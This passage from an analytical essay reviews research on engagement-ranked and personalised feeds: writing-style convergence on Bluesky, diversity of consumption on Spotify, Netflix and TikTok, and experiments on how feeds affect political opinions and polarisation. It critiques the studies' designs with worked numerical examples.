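| Similarity to the feed in meaning | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
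| Average word length | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Use of "I" | −0.37 | −0.06 | −0.23 |
| Angry words | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Style here means pronouns and other small words that have little to do with a post's topic. Pal and colleagues also conclude that people's writing became more formal. Internet slang did decline, but the exposed users' writing became very slightly more personal, by less than 0.05 on the study's main index of analytical versus personal writing.

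Some of the convergence could come from how it was measured. The study compared the average of all of a person's posts in a period with the feed's average. Averaging cancels out the oddities of single posts, so people who post more will tend to look more similar to a feed on the same subjects. Suppose every post is one part typical feed content and two parts something random. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average of four such posts would score 0.71 and the average of sixteen would score 0.89, with no difference in how anyone writes. Matching made the groups similar in how often they had posted beforehand, but if people posted more once they had found a feed they liked, they could still seem to converge on it.

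### Why a first like is not random exposure

The larger problem is selection. Suppose Ilse starts an evening course in public health in March. She begins to like posts from the Science feed, and her own posts start to include more sample sizes and longer words. The study would count her as exposed from March and attribute the change in her writing to the feed, although the course explains both the likes and the change. Matching her with someone who wrote like her until February wouldn't solve this, because earlier posts wouldn't show whether that person was also about to enrol on the course.

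Random assignment would make people who were already about to change equally likely to end up in either group. Grouping people by their first like tends to put those who were about to change in the same group, because people tend to like something around the time they become interested in it.

Engagement is also a loose measure of who saw a feed. A post in the News feed reaches its author's followers too, so someone could like it without ever opening the feed. Someone who read the feed every day for months but never liked anything would count as unexposed. The definition also includes people whose own posts appeared in a feed. A biologist whose posts about enzymes were picked up by the Science feed would count as exposed to it, and their later posts would no doubt resemble the feed's even if they never read it.

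Pal and colleagues accept that their design doesn't establish causation, though elsewhere they write that feed exposure "drives" change. The matched groups also weren't identical. For Blacksky, six of the 520 measured characteristics still differed by more than the researchers' limit of 0.15 standard deviations. That matters for the 0.13 difference in angry words, but hardly for the 0.43 difference in style.

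### Two Bluesky studies that seem to disagree

The studies barely conflict on anger. If ranking increased angry posting by 0.13 or 0.14 standard deviations, an experiment with 667 people per group would miss the effect about one time in three. The disagreement is over the larger effects on style and meaning, where the studies measured different things. Brady and colleagues focused on outrage, toxicity and how much people engaged. Someone could start using longer words and fewer pronouns without posting any more outrage. The public accounts of the experiment don't mention pronouns.

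The experiment also assigned feeds at random, while people in the matched study had sought out a subject or a community, and people have good reasons to sound like a community they want to join. Pal and colleagues found that people who wrote more original posts ended up closer to Blacksky's language but further from that of News, which makes sense if they were talking with the Blacksky community but only about the news. These three feeds also don't seem much like the engagement-ranked feeds of TikTok or Facebook. Each is defined by a topic or a community, and people might pick up the language of a mailing list in much the same way.

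Writing styles may also take longer than eight weeks to change. But many users in the matched study can't have had much longer than that, because Bluesky opened to the public only in February 2024, a month before the data end. Newcomers were also learning how people write on Bluesky in general.

Selection could account for the whole difference, and an encouragement design could test this. Bluesky could suggest the Science feed to a random half of new users and compare how the two halves write a year later. Some people would ignore the suggestion, and others would find the feed on their own. If the half that got the suggestion wrote more like the feed, their existing interests couldn't explain the difference.

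### When everyone's feed is ranked

Both large randomized experiments affected only a few users and left the rest of the platform unchanged. The Twitter boost covered about 0.8 per cent of active users. On Bluesky, the 2,000 participants saw different posts, but their own posts still went to the same followers, whose feeds hadn't changed. An angry post got no more likes than it would have otherwise, so nobody had a new reason to write one.

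If a platform ranks everyone's feed by engagement, both routes operate at once. *Posting Politics* models what might follow. Two producers each choose a political position to reach as many people as possible, given what the other is doing. Usually in such models, both move towards the centre, but on social media people also engage with posts they strongly disagree with. If enough people do this, the producers move apart, even though neither they nor their audience hold polarised views. The dissertation supports this with interviews with people who make political content, including media staff for members of Congress.

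Ranking can also change what a platform contains by affecting who keeps posting. Srinivasan argues that because the first few reactions matter most, a platform may do well to show some weak posts to encourage the people who wrote them, some of whom will later write better ones. A feed that directs nearly all attention to a few hits discourages these people instead. Suppose ten people post about climbing and ten about the accordion, and half of the accordionists quit because nobody responds. Climbing then rises from half of the posts to two-thirds, even though nobody has switched topics.

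## Does personalisation narrow what people watch and seek?

Some researchers have found that personalised recommendations narrow people's choices, and others have found that they broaden them, partly because the studies measured different things. Most research on viewing takes the supply of videos, films or songs as given, so it does not cover the effects of changes in what people post. If half the accordionists on a platform stop posting, for example, viewers will find fewer accordion videos however the platform ranks their feeds.

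### Three kinds of variety

Suppose Ilse's last ten videos were four about climbing, three about the accordion, two about nursing and one about local politics. Mira's were eight about running, one about painting and one about cooking. A simple way to compare them is to square each topic's share of a person's viewing and add up the squares:

Ilse: 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Mira: 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66

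The total is 1 for someone who watches a single topic, and it falls as viewing spreads out. Economists call this total the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and mostly use it to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Dividing 1 by the index gives a more intuitive number. Ilse's viewing is as varied as if she had split it equally among 3.3 topics, and Mira's as if she had split hers equally among 1.5.

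The index can measure variety within one person's viewing. Researchers can also pool everyone's viewing and calculate the index across items, which shows how far a few hits dominate the platform. Or they can compare users to see how much their choices overlap.

The three can move in different directions. In the example from Holtz and colleagues described earlier, four people went from one item each to the same two items, so everyone's choices broadened and converged. Choices can also narrow and diverge. Suppose four people all divide their time equally between A and B, and a new recommender then steers each of them to a different single item, A, B, C or D. Viewing across the platform is now spread over four items instead of two, so hits are less dominant, although each person watches half as many items as before.

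The answer also depends on how researchers group the items. If they split Mira's running videos into four about marathons, two about trail running and two about shoes, her index falls to 0.26 and her viewing looks more varied than Ilse's. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) note in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that someone who alternates between two Beatles songs gets the same score on such measures as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. To account for this, they used 850 million playlists to place songs on a kind of map, where songs that often share a playlist are close together, and measured how tightly each listener's songs cluster.

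### Spotify in 2019

Anderson and colleagues measured the variety of music played by more than 100 million Spotify listeners in July 2019. For the great majority of paying subscribers, the music Spotify chose was less varied than the music they chose themselves. Subscribers whose listening had broadened over the previous year had also tended to shift from Spotify's selections towards their own playlists.

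This doesn't show that the recommendations narrowed anyone's listening. People may put on an automatic radio station when they want more of the same and search when they want a change. The study also counted charts and editor-made playlists as Spotify's choices, so not all the music in that category was personalised. Much of the difference in variety between listeners seems to be lasting, whatever its cause. Scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for consecutive months.

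Holtz and colleagues randomly assigned 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service to one of two groups. For two weeks in spring 2019, both groups saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the app's home screen. One group got recommendations based on their music listening, and the other got the podcasts most popular with people of their own age group, gender and country. Personalised recommendations increased podcast streams by 29 per cent. Among people who streamed any podcasts, variety across categories such as comedy and true crime was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised recommendations, and the differences between listeners were about 6 per cent larger.

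However, the study covered people's first few podcasts. Subscribers in the comparison group streamed an average of 0.08 podcasts each, so most streamed none. Someone who streams a single podcast in one category has a variety score of zero, but if Spotify has tagged that podcast as both comedy and true crime, it counts as an even split between two categories. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the fall in variety could come from personalised picks having fewer tags.

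Personalisation also changed who streamed a podcast at all, which makes the two groups of listeners hard to compare. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either set of picks, and found that personalisation reduced the variety of what these people streamed too. But they also streamed slightly fewer podcasts with the personalised picks, which alone would tend to lower their variety scores.

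The experiment is one of the few to look at what people seek out as well as what they accept. When people reached podcasts by searching, through their library or elsewhere outside the home screen, variety was 3.3 per cent lower in the personalised group. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect people's preferences. But the way the suggestions were displayed could also explain the difference. The row of suggestions disappeared once someone had streamed or followed a podcast, so a listener who enjoyed the first episode might well go to their library for the second, which the study would count as seeking it out.

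Another study from that period, *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020), found that people who adopted Spotify listened to a wider range of music. After adjusting for the wider range, it also found that their listening became less like other people's. But new subscribers get a vast catalogue as well as recommendations, and the catalogue may account for much of the extra range.

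### Eight million Netflix subscribers

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent experiment, which Netflix ran between February and April 2025. Netflix froze the recommender for some of 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days, while the others received every improvement its engineers made. The engineers changed the ranking models and their training data, adjusted the weight given to plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings, and added separate rankers for particular parts of the app. None of the changes deliberately favoured obscure titles.

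| | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Number of different titles played | +1.2% |
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |

Concentration here is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, calculated across titles for all subscribers in a group. The improved recommender showed the most popular 5 per cent of titles less often. Most of the share they lost went to the next 45 per cent, and the bottom half hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender suggests hits when it can't predict what else someone would like. A better one can identify the audience for a moderately popular film from less data, but the most obscure titles still have too little data for this.

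These results describe the platform as a whole. The only direct evidence of variety within one person's viewing is the number of different titles, which rose by more than the hours watched, so people tried slightly more titles per hour. That fits the view that recommendations broaden choices by making unfamiliar titles less risky. But Aridor and colleagues don't report variety in genre or subject. If a subscriber watches two lesser-known Scandinavian murder series instead of one hit, the title count rises and concentration falls, even if they only ever watch murder series.

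The subscribers also came to rely slightly more on the recommender. The share of sessions that began with a recommended title, rather than a search or an unfinished series, rose by 0.5 per cent. The change is tiny, and it is only a rough indication of how much people seek out for themselves.

Both groups had personalised recommendations throughout, so the experiment measured only the effect of two months of improvements. To compare personalisation with none, Zielnicki and colleagues used a statistical model of how two million American subscribers choose what to watch. In the model, replacing Netflix's recommender with a list of popular titles reduces engagement by 12 per cent and makes viewing less diverse. Going back to the sort of recommender Netflix used about ten years earlier reduces engagement by 4 per cent and also makes viewing less diverse. Recommending titles at random reduces engagement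 by 16 per cent and hardly increases diversity.

Netflix employed or paid everyone who wrote the two papers, and a finding that its recommender increases both engagement and diversity suits the company. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that better personalisation can make viewing less concentrated on hits.

### The diversity paradox

Some researchers have found that recommenders make each person's choices more varied but different people's choices more alike, a pattern they call the diversity paradox. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) argue that the finding about each person's choices largely comes from comparing people at a single moment.

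Barlacchi and colleagues simulated two years of choices by 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, a music site, starting from their real purchases or listening. Each simulated choice had a fixed chance, called the adoption rate, of coming from a list of 20 recommendations. Otherwise, the simulated users chose for themselves. The recommender was retrained every month on the latest choices. They repeated the simulation with eight kinds of recommender and with adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 per cent.

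At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly than those who relied on them less. On Amazon, the differences were small and depended on the recommender. But when Barlacchi and colleagues followed each group over time, the variety in each person's choices fell month after month, no matter how much the group relied on recommendations.

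An invented example shows that both findings can be true. As in the comparison of Ilse and Mira, the table gives the variety of people's viewing as the number of topics that would produce the same variety if each were watched equally.

| Share of choices taken from recommendations | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 9 | 7 |

Both groups in the table lost two topics, whether or not they relied on recommendations. A researcher who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that recommendations broaden people's viewing, because those who rely on them end up watching seven topics and the others four. In the simulation, too, the adoption rate mainly affected how varied people's viewing was at the start and had little effect on how that variety changed afterwards.

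Simulated users who never took a recommendation (an adoption rate of zero) also narrowed, so the recommender can't have caused their narrowing.

A more likely cause is the way the simulated users chose for themselves. Every month, each user got a set of options, of which 40 per cent were the items they had chosen most often, 40 per cent were the most popular items overall and 20 per cent were random items they had never tried. This gave users strong habits. They chose among these options based on each item's popularity, with a small bonus for rare items, and on chance. The formula doesn't represent liking jazz more than metal, except that someone who has played a lot of jazz will keep finding it among their options.

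The assumptions about recommendations matter just as much. A simulated user picked from the list of 20 with a probability proportional to each item's score, so even the twentieth had some chance. This produces more varied choices than going back to old favourites. A person who always plays the first item would get much less variety from the same list. The simulated users also bought or played exactly as many items each day as the real people had, so a recommender couldn't broaden their choices by getting them to try more things.

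I would expect some of the decline to come from the measure itself. 

Barlacchi and colleagues measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if a person has played every artist in their history equally often, and approaches 1 if a few artists account for nearly everything. If a listener has played two artists ten times each and then tries a third once, her coefficient rises from 0 to 0.29, which counts as a loss of variety even though she has just tried something new. On the index used for Ilse and Mira, her variety would rise slightly, from 2 artists to 2.2.

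The coefficient can also rise as a customer's purchase history gets longer, even if their tastes don't change. Suppose half of a customer's purchases are coffee and the rest are divided equally among ten other products. After one packet of coffee and one box of tea, the coefficient is 0. After 200 purchases, 100 of coffee and 10 of each other product, it is 0.41. The fall in variety at every adoption rate may therefore partly reflect two years of accumulating data.

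In the simulation, the same recommender could make people much more alike in one catalogue and only slightly more alike in another. On Amazon, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases as the adoption rate rose from zero to 100 per cent. With one of these, coffee sold 36 per cent more at an adoption rate of 80 per cent than at 20 per cent, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. On Last.fm, where users had far more items to choose from, overlap rose by 15 per cent at most.

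### Sixty-eight accounts on TikTok

Automated accounts can show what a real platform does, which simulated users can't. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 such accounts, which posed as Americans aged 18 to 24. Most had an interest in one of four polarising topics (the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics) and took one side on it. Nearly all would also watch cooking videos, a neutral topic for comparison.

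Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 suitable videos. It then spent up to an hour a day on the For You page, for 15 days in most cases. A language model classified each video as suitable for the account or not, based on its description and soundtrack. The account watched suitable videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and scrolled past the rest after a second or two.

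Thirty-two accounts each began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on a polarising topic. Soon about 70 per cent of the videos in their feeds matched these interests, but almost all of those were about cooking. After three days, the accounts watched another 25 videos on their polarising topic, which had little effect on their feeds.

Another 32 accounts started with the polarising topic alone and watched cooking videos only if they appeared. The table shows how many videos on each topic they received, with eight accounts per topic.

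| Topic | Videos on the topic over 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds of the first three groups. But in the politics accounts' feeds, politics soon made up 60 to 80 per cent of videos and cooking about a quarter, and these shares stayed roughly the same. Other topics made up only 10 to 20 per cent, except towards the end of the third and sixth days, when TikTok briefly showed these accounts mostly unrelated videos.

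TikTok therefore kept testing other subjects, even on accounts that never responded to them. Its chance of finding a neglected interest this way depends on how many subjects it has to cover. Suppose Mira watches 100 videos a day, and 15 of them are outside her known interests. If TikTok spread those 15 evenly over 50 subjects, she would see a painting video about twice a week. With 500 subjects, she would see one about once a month.

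The shift to cooking is harder to interpret. Pecher and colleagues doubt that cooking's popularity fully explains it, because the leading vaccine hashtags are about as popular as those on US politics, which cooking did not displace. They see signs that TikTok suppresses topics associated with misinformation. They also report that TikTok often withheld search results on climate change, which supports this.

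But the accounts' rules gave cooking an advantage. The accounts liked every suitable cooking video, but liked a vaccine video only if it took their side. If half of the vaccine videos took the other side, an account would like only half of them but nearly all of the cooking videos. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement would then favour cooking, just as Mira's favoured running over painting, even without a policy on misinformation. The politics accounts followed the same rule, so it can't be the whole explanation. TikTok may also have had more videos that took the politics accounts' side than videos that took the vaccine accounts' side.

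Unlike people, automated accounts never get bored, and their interests are fixed, so they can't discover a new one among the unrelated 10 to 20 per cent of videos. A person may watch a video without liking it, or share one without finishing it, but these accounts always gave the same three signals together. They also never pressed TikTok's "not interested" button. Pecher and colleagues add that the platform may treat new accounts differently from established ones. The audit is therefore good evidence of what TikTok offers an account with rigid tastes, but the account's programmers decided in advance what it would watch.

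### An interest the feed never tested

The bedtime reminders described earlier, which a platform tested on real people, raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent. Luo and colleagues think the campaign moved the recommender out of an "inaction zone", where a neglected interest produces too little evidence to change the feed.

Mira's feed could be in the same position, with an estimate for painting based on five likes in twenty videos. Now that she paints watercolours, she would like about four of the next ten, bringing her total to nine out of thirty, or 30 per cent, level with running. This would take one evening if the feed showed her all ten painting videos that night, five weeks at two a week, and most of a year at one a month. If the feed showed her none, it would never happen.

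The campaign was a much smaller test than that, boosting at most one video per person in feeds of about 400 videos a day. Yet late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

Luo and colleagues also estimate that the effect on people who saw a reminder because of the boost was a 93 per cent increase in late-night use. This figure is misleading because it compares the increase with the average late-night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night that week. The people who saw a reminder must already have been heavier night-time users, so their own use presumably rose by a smaller percentage.

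The campaign changed what the platform recommended as well as how long people watched. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games videos in people's feeds was 3.9 per cent higher in the treatment group than in the control group, the share of book videos was 2.4 per cent lower, and the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.6 per cent higher. On a feed of 400 videos a day, that is about four more games videos a week and one more celebrity video every three weeks. These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder, so the changes for those who did were probably larger.

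Oddly, reminders from celebrities boosted games more than celebrity content. According to Luo and colleagues, the subjects that gained most were those that celebrity fans had already tended to see in their feeds, which suggests that the recommender had learned something general about these users. But people may also watch different things late at night. If games are especially popular then, staying on the app later would raise their share even if the recommender had learned nothing new.

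Other evidence also suggests that the recommender had learned what people wanted to watch. Use of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, stayed the same, so the reminders probably hadn't just made people fonder of the app. People also became more likely to watch the videos the feed offered on nearly all subjects, as they would if its choices had improved.

Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among users whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the platform had the most left to learn about them. The estimates followed that pattern, with increases of 1.1 and 1.7 per cent in the two middle groups and less in the others. But the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance, so they give the prediction little support.

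The experiment is stronger evidence that a brief test can alter a feed for weeks than that it makes the feed more varied. Luo and colleagues report the average share of each subject, not the variety of each person's feed. A few games videos would broaden the feed of someone who had never seen one, but a devoted gamer who got more of them and fewer videos about books would have a narrower feed.

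## Do feeds change opinions and group loyalties?

Researchers have tested the political effects of feeds more thoroughly than most of their other effects. In several experiments, they randomly chose whose feeds to change, so differences between people who choose different feeds can't explain the results. In some, they also asked participants which party they identified with, which for many Americans is part of who they are, and asked separately what they thought about particular issues.

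Opinions and group loyalties can change independently. For example, someone can change their mind about immigration and still be a Democrat. Political scientists call identification with a party partisanship. They also measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, often using a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party's voters 75 degrees and the other party's 35 has a gap of 40. Partisanship is more clearly part of a person's self-concept than opinions or affective polarisation are.

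### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known early experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users newest-first feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarisation did not change significantly.

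In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranking but lowered the scores of posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared a user's politics. The experiment had 23,377 participants and also lasted three months. On a typical day, people with ordinary feeds saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources. People with the altered feeds saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them.

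People with the altered feeds were also more likely to react to a like-minded post when they saw one. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views. This goes further than the experiment can show, because attitudes that don't change during three months of a different feed could still have come partly from ten years of the old one.

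Posts about political or social issues also made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median user saw on Facebook, so even a large change to the feed altered a small part of their political information. The researchers reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it because they thought it could be unethical to risk making polarisation worse. They note that adding such content might do more harm than removing it does good.

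### Switching X's ranking on and off

Taking ranking away from people who are used to it doesn't show what happens when people first get it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both adding and removing ranking in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked feed, which included posts from accounts they didn't follow, and a newest-first feed of posts from accounts they followed. The ranked feed was the default, and 76 per cent of participants were using it when the experiment started. Without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

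The experiment therefore had four groups. The figures are percentages. The first row gives the average share of people's policy priorities that Republicans stressed, such as immigration and crime.

| | Stayed newest-first | Newest-first to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to newest-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
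| Negative towards Ukraine's president | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Switching the ranking on made people's opinions more conservative, by 0.11 standard deviations for policy priorities and 0.12 for an index of all the questions on policy and current events. At 0.12, the average person who switched was more conservative than about 55 per cent of those who hadn't, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. For every 18 people who switched, about one more called the investigations of Trump unacceptable than would have otherwise.

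Neither change affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. For people who switched the ranking on, the estimate was −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error that excludes changes larger than about 0.04. Over those seven weeks, the ranked feed changed some people's views on the news but didn't noticeably change which side they were on or how they felt about the other side.

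The direction of the change presumably depends more on X than on engagement ranking in general. In 2023, the ranked feed showed users, including Democrats, a higher proportion of conservative posts than the newest-first feed did. It also showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. About half the posts in each feed were political, which may be one reason this experiment found an effect on opinions and the Facebook experiments didn't.

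### Why switching it off changed nothing

People who switched off the ranked feed kept their opinions. On the index of all the questions, they were, if anything, very slightly more conservative than those who stayed on it. The estimate is precise enough to rule out that switching off reversed even a third of the effect of switching on.

Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts people follow while using the ranked feed, whose posts they still see after switching it off. Suppose Mira uses the newest-first feed and follows 90 accounts that each post once a day. She tries the ranked feed and follows ten activists she finds there. When she goes back to the newest-first feed, one post in ten comes from an activist if the activists also post once a day. If they post five times a day, they account for more than a third of her feed.

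The data fit this explanation. People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, while people who switched it off didn't unfollow any particular kind of account. If people who had switched the ranking on had gone back to the newest-first feed after seven weeks, it would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. However, the researchers could check whom people followed for only 556 of the 1,206 participants who started on the newest-first feed. They estimated the increase in following conservative accounts at 3.7 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 7.

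Another experiment supports part of this explanation, that following someone can change a person's opinions. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers used quizzes with rewards to get young American adults to follow five video creators each during the 2024 election campaign. People who followed progressive-minded creators became more politically engaged, and their policy views moved left. But the researchers chose the creators, so the experiment doesn't show that a ranked feed leads people to follow activists.

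Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. This also fits the idea that the accounts people follow affect polarisation, because people who leave stop seeing posts from those accounts. But leaving also gives them more free time, which could explain the change instead.

The asymmetry may also arise because participants had chosen their original feeds. The quarter who used the newest-first feed had opted out of the default. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and they may have cared more about controlling what they saw, so they may have reacted differently when their feed changed. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics made little difference to the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for personality.

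I find the table itself suggestive here.

Seven weeks after switching the ranking on, people gave much the same answers as those who had been using it all along. If the effect kept growing for years, the long-term users should have shown a much larger one. The two groups had chosen different feeds, so this comparison is weaker than the experiment itself, and the investigations of Trump were too recent for years of exposure to matter. But the similar answers are consistent with an effect that appears quickly and then levels off.

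### Five other ways to rank a feed

Platforms could rank posts in many ways besides by engagement or newest first. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own. The 9,386 American participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The experiment ran for about six months around the 2024 presidential election.

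One ranking placed posts and comments higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second did the same and also placed insults and outrage lower. A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value. The fifth added news from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

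On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The thermometer gap, which averaged about 40 degrees, fell by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so this would undo around two and a half years of growth. But a person probably wouldn't notice the change, which might mean rating the two parties' voters at 74 and 35.5 instead of 75 and 35.

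The result is also less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers had planned ten main outcomes, and if the rankings had no effect, at least one of ten unrelated measures would still move this far by chance about one time in five. The fall in the thermometer gap, taken alone, isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. All five rankings produced estimates in the same direction, which supports the result, but less strongly than if each ranking had had its own comparison group.

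The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and an average change of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who got the added news or the posts that challenged stereotypes. They also spent about 20 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and about 20 more on X.

These small effects came from limited exposure to the changed feeds. The extension worked only on computers, where participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms. Their phones still showed them the usual feeds. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though the groups dropped out at similar rates. As in the Bluesky experiment, everyone else's feed stayed the same.

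A more targeted change had a somewhat larger effect. In a study published in 2025, another team used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down people's feeds on X. Beckwith, in a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that this changed people's feelings towards the opposing party within days. Stray and colleagues report a 2.1-degree reduction in polarisation after ten days. X's own ranking may not have changed affective polarisation in 2023 because it altered so much of the feed at once, including adding a lot of entertainment, while this experiment targeted only the posts most likely to make people dislike each other.

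Even so, these experiments measured how people felt about the parties, and those feelings can change without changing party identity. A Democrat can feel two degrees warmer towards Republicans and still identify just as strongly as a Democrat.

### Half a video's difference

Researchers can also build their own platform so that they control what it recommends. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments with a total of 8,883 participants on a site that looked like YouTube and showed real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

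In the first three experiments, people watched a video and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For half the participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the rest, three did. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people chose but hardly changed their opinions. Most of the estimated effects on opinion were indistinguishable from zero. The largest exception was a shift of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, among moderates who had started with a conservative video about the minimum wage. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the researchers could rule out an average shift above 0.04, which is equivalent to 16 per cent of them moving one step on every five-point question.

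The published abstract describes these changes to the recommendations as "heavy-handed" and argues that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say that algorithms polarise people. But the changes had little effect on what people watched. Slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Each person chose at most four videos, so the difference was at most about a quarter of a video per liberal and half a video per conservative, which is probably too little to change many people's opinions about guns.

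The fourth experiment showed people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectably greater effect on opinions than the others. Moderates' opinions did depend on whether they saw a liberal or a conservative sequence, so the videos could persuade people.

In a 2026 experiment with short written posts, ranking affected opinions. For the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 1,000 Americans gave their views on six topics, read feeds of three posts and then gave their views again. Personalised engagement ranking showed readers posts that people on their own political side had approved of. This left them with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking tested, yet they rated these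 feeds as more insightful.

The two sets of results are compatible because the feeds differed. Even the slanted feed on the YouTube-like site always offered at least one video from the other side, while personalised ranking in the Copenhagen experiment chose posts for their appeal to one side. People also gave their second answers straight after reading, when an argument is easiest to remember. Neither experiment shows what they would have thought a month later.

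### What a few months can and can't rule out

Together, these experiments make it unlikely that changing established users' feeds for a few weeks or months has a large average effect on their politics. They would have easily detected a shift of half a standard deviation. They are also evidence against the claim that ranked feeds quickly turn ordinary adults into partisans, since this didn't happen in any of the groups studied.

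But an average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose ranking moves 1 per cent of users by a full standard deviation and has no effect on anyone else. The average moves by 0.01 standard deviations, too little for any of these experiments to detect. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020, so 1 per cent would be 2.3 million people. Nyhan and colleagues looked for stronger effects in many subgroups, such as people with more extreme views, and found none, but the people most affected might have nothing in common that a survey measures.

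Slow change is also hard to rule out. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations every three months would be too small to detect in a three-month experiment, but would reach 0.4 after ten years if the shifts added up, though the pattern on X suggests they may not. Stray and colleagues think their six months were long enough to capture the full effect, because experience in the industry suggests that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But how quickly people adjust to a product is weak evidence of how long they take to change their loyalties.

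The participants had also been using these platforms before the experiments began. If ranking has its main effect in someone's first months on a platform, an experiment on established users would not detect it. Switching off the ranked feed would then change nothing, as happened on X, even if the feed had already had a large effect. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, but they tested the removal of like-minded posts, which those people had already been seeing.

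A platform could test this by randomly assigning new users to one feed or the other and surveying them for several years. Many would switch feeds or leave, but the comparison would begin before ranking had affected whom they followed. For people who had already used other ranked feeds, it would measure only the effect of adding one more.

### Party loyalty and the rest of a person

Partisanship is probably one of the harder parts of identity to change. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, and many had presumably supported the same party through several elections. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that partisanship may be too rigid to shift during such a short experiment. Survey questions about it are also rather coarse, so a Democrat's enthusiasm for the party can decline for years before they choose a different answer.

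Other parts of an identity may be less settled. Hao knew he was bisexual for decades before it became important to him, and the Chinese students mentioned earlier became noticeably clearer about who they were within half a year. A 15-year-old who has just taken up climbing has had far less time to get used to that identity than a 50-year-old who has supported the same party for thirty years. The 50-year-old's loyalty is therefore a poor guide to whether feeds change these less settled identities, though none of these examples shows that they do.

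The amount of exposure may differ too. If politics makes up 7 per cent of someone's feed and climbing makes up 70, an experiment on politics tests a small part of what the feed might do to them. But people who see a lot of climbing posts often climb, and their time at the crag may affect them more than anything on their phones.
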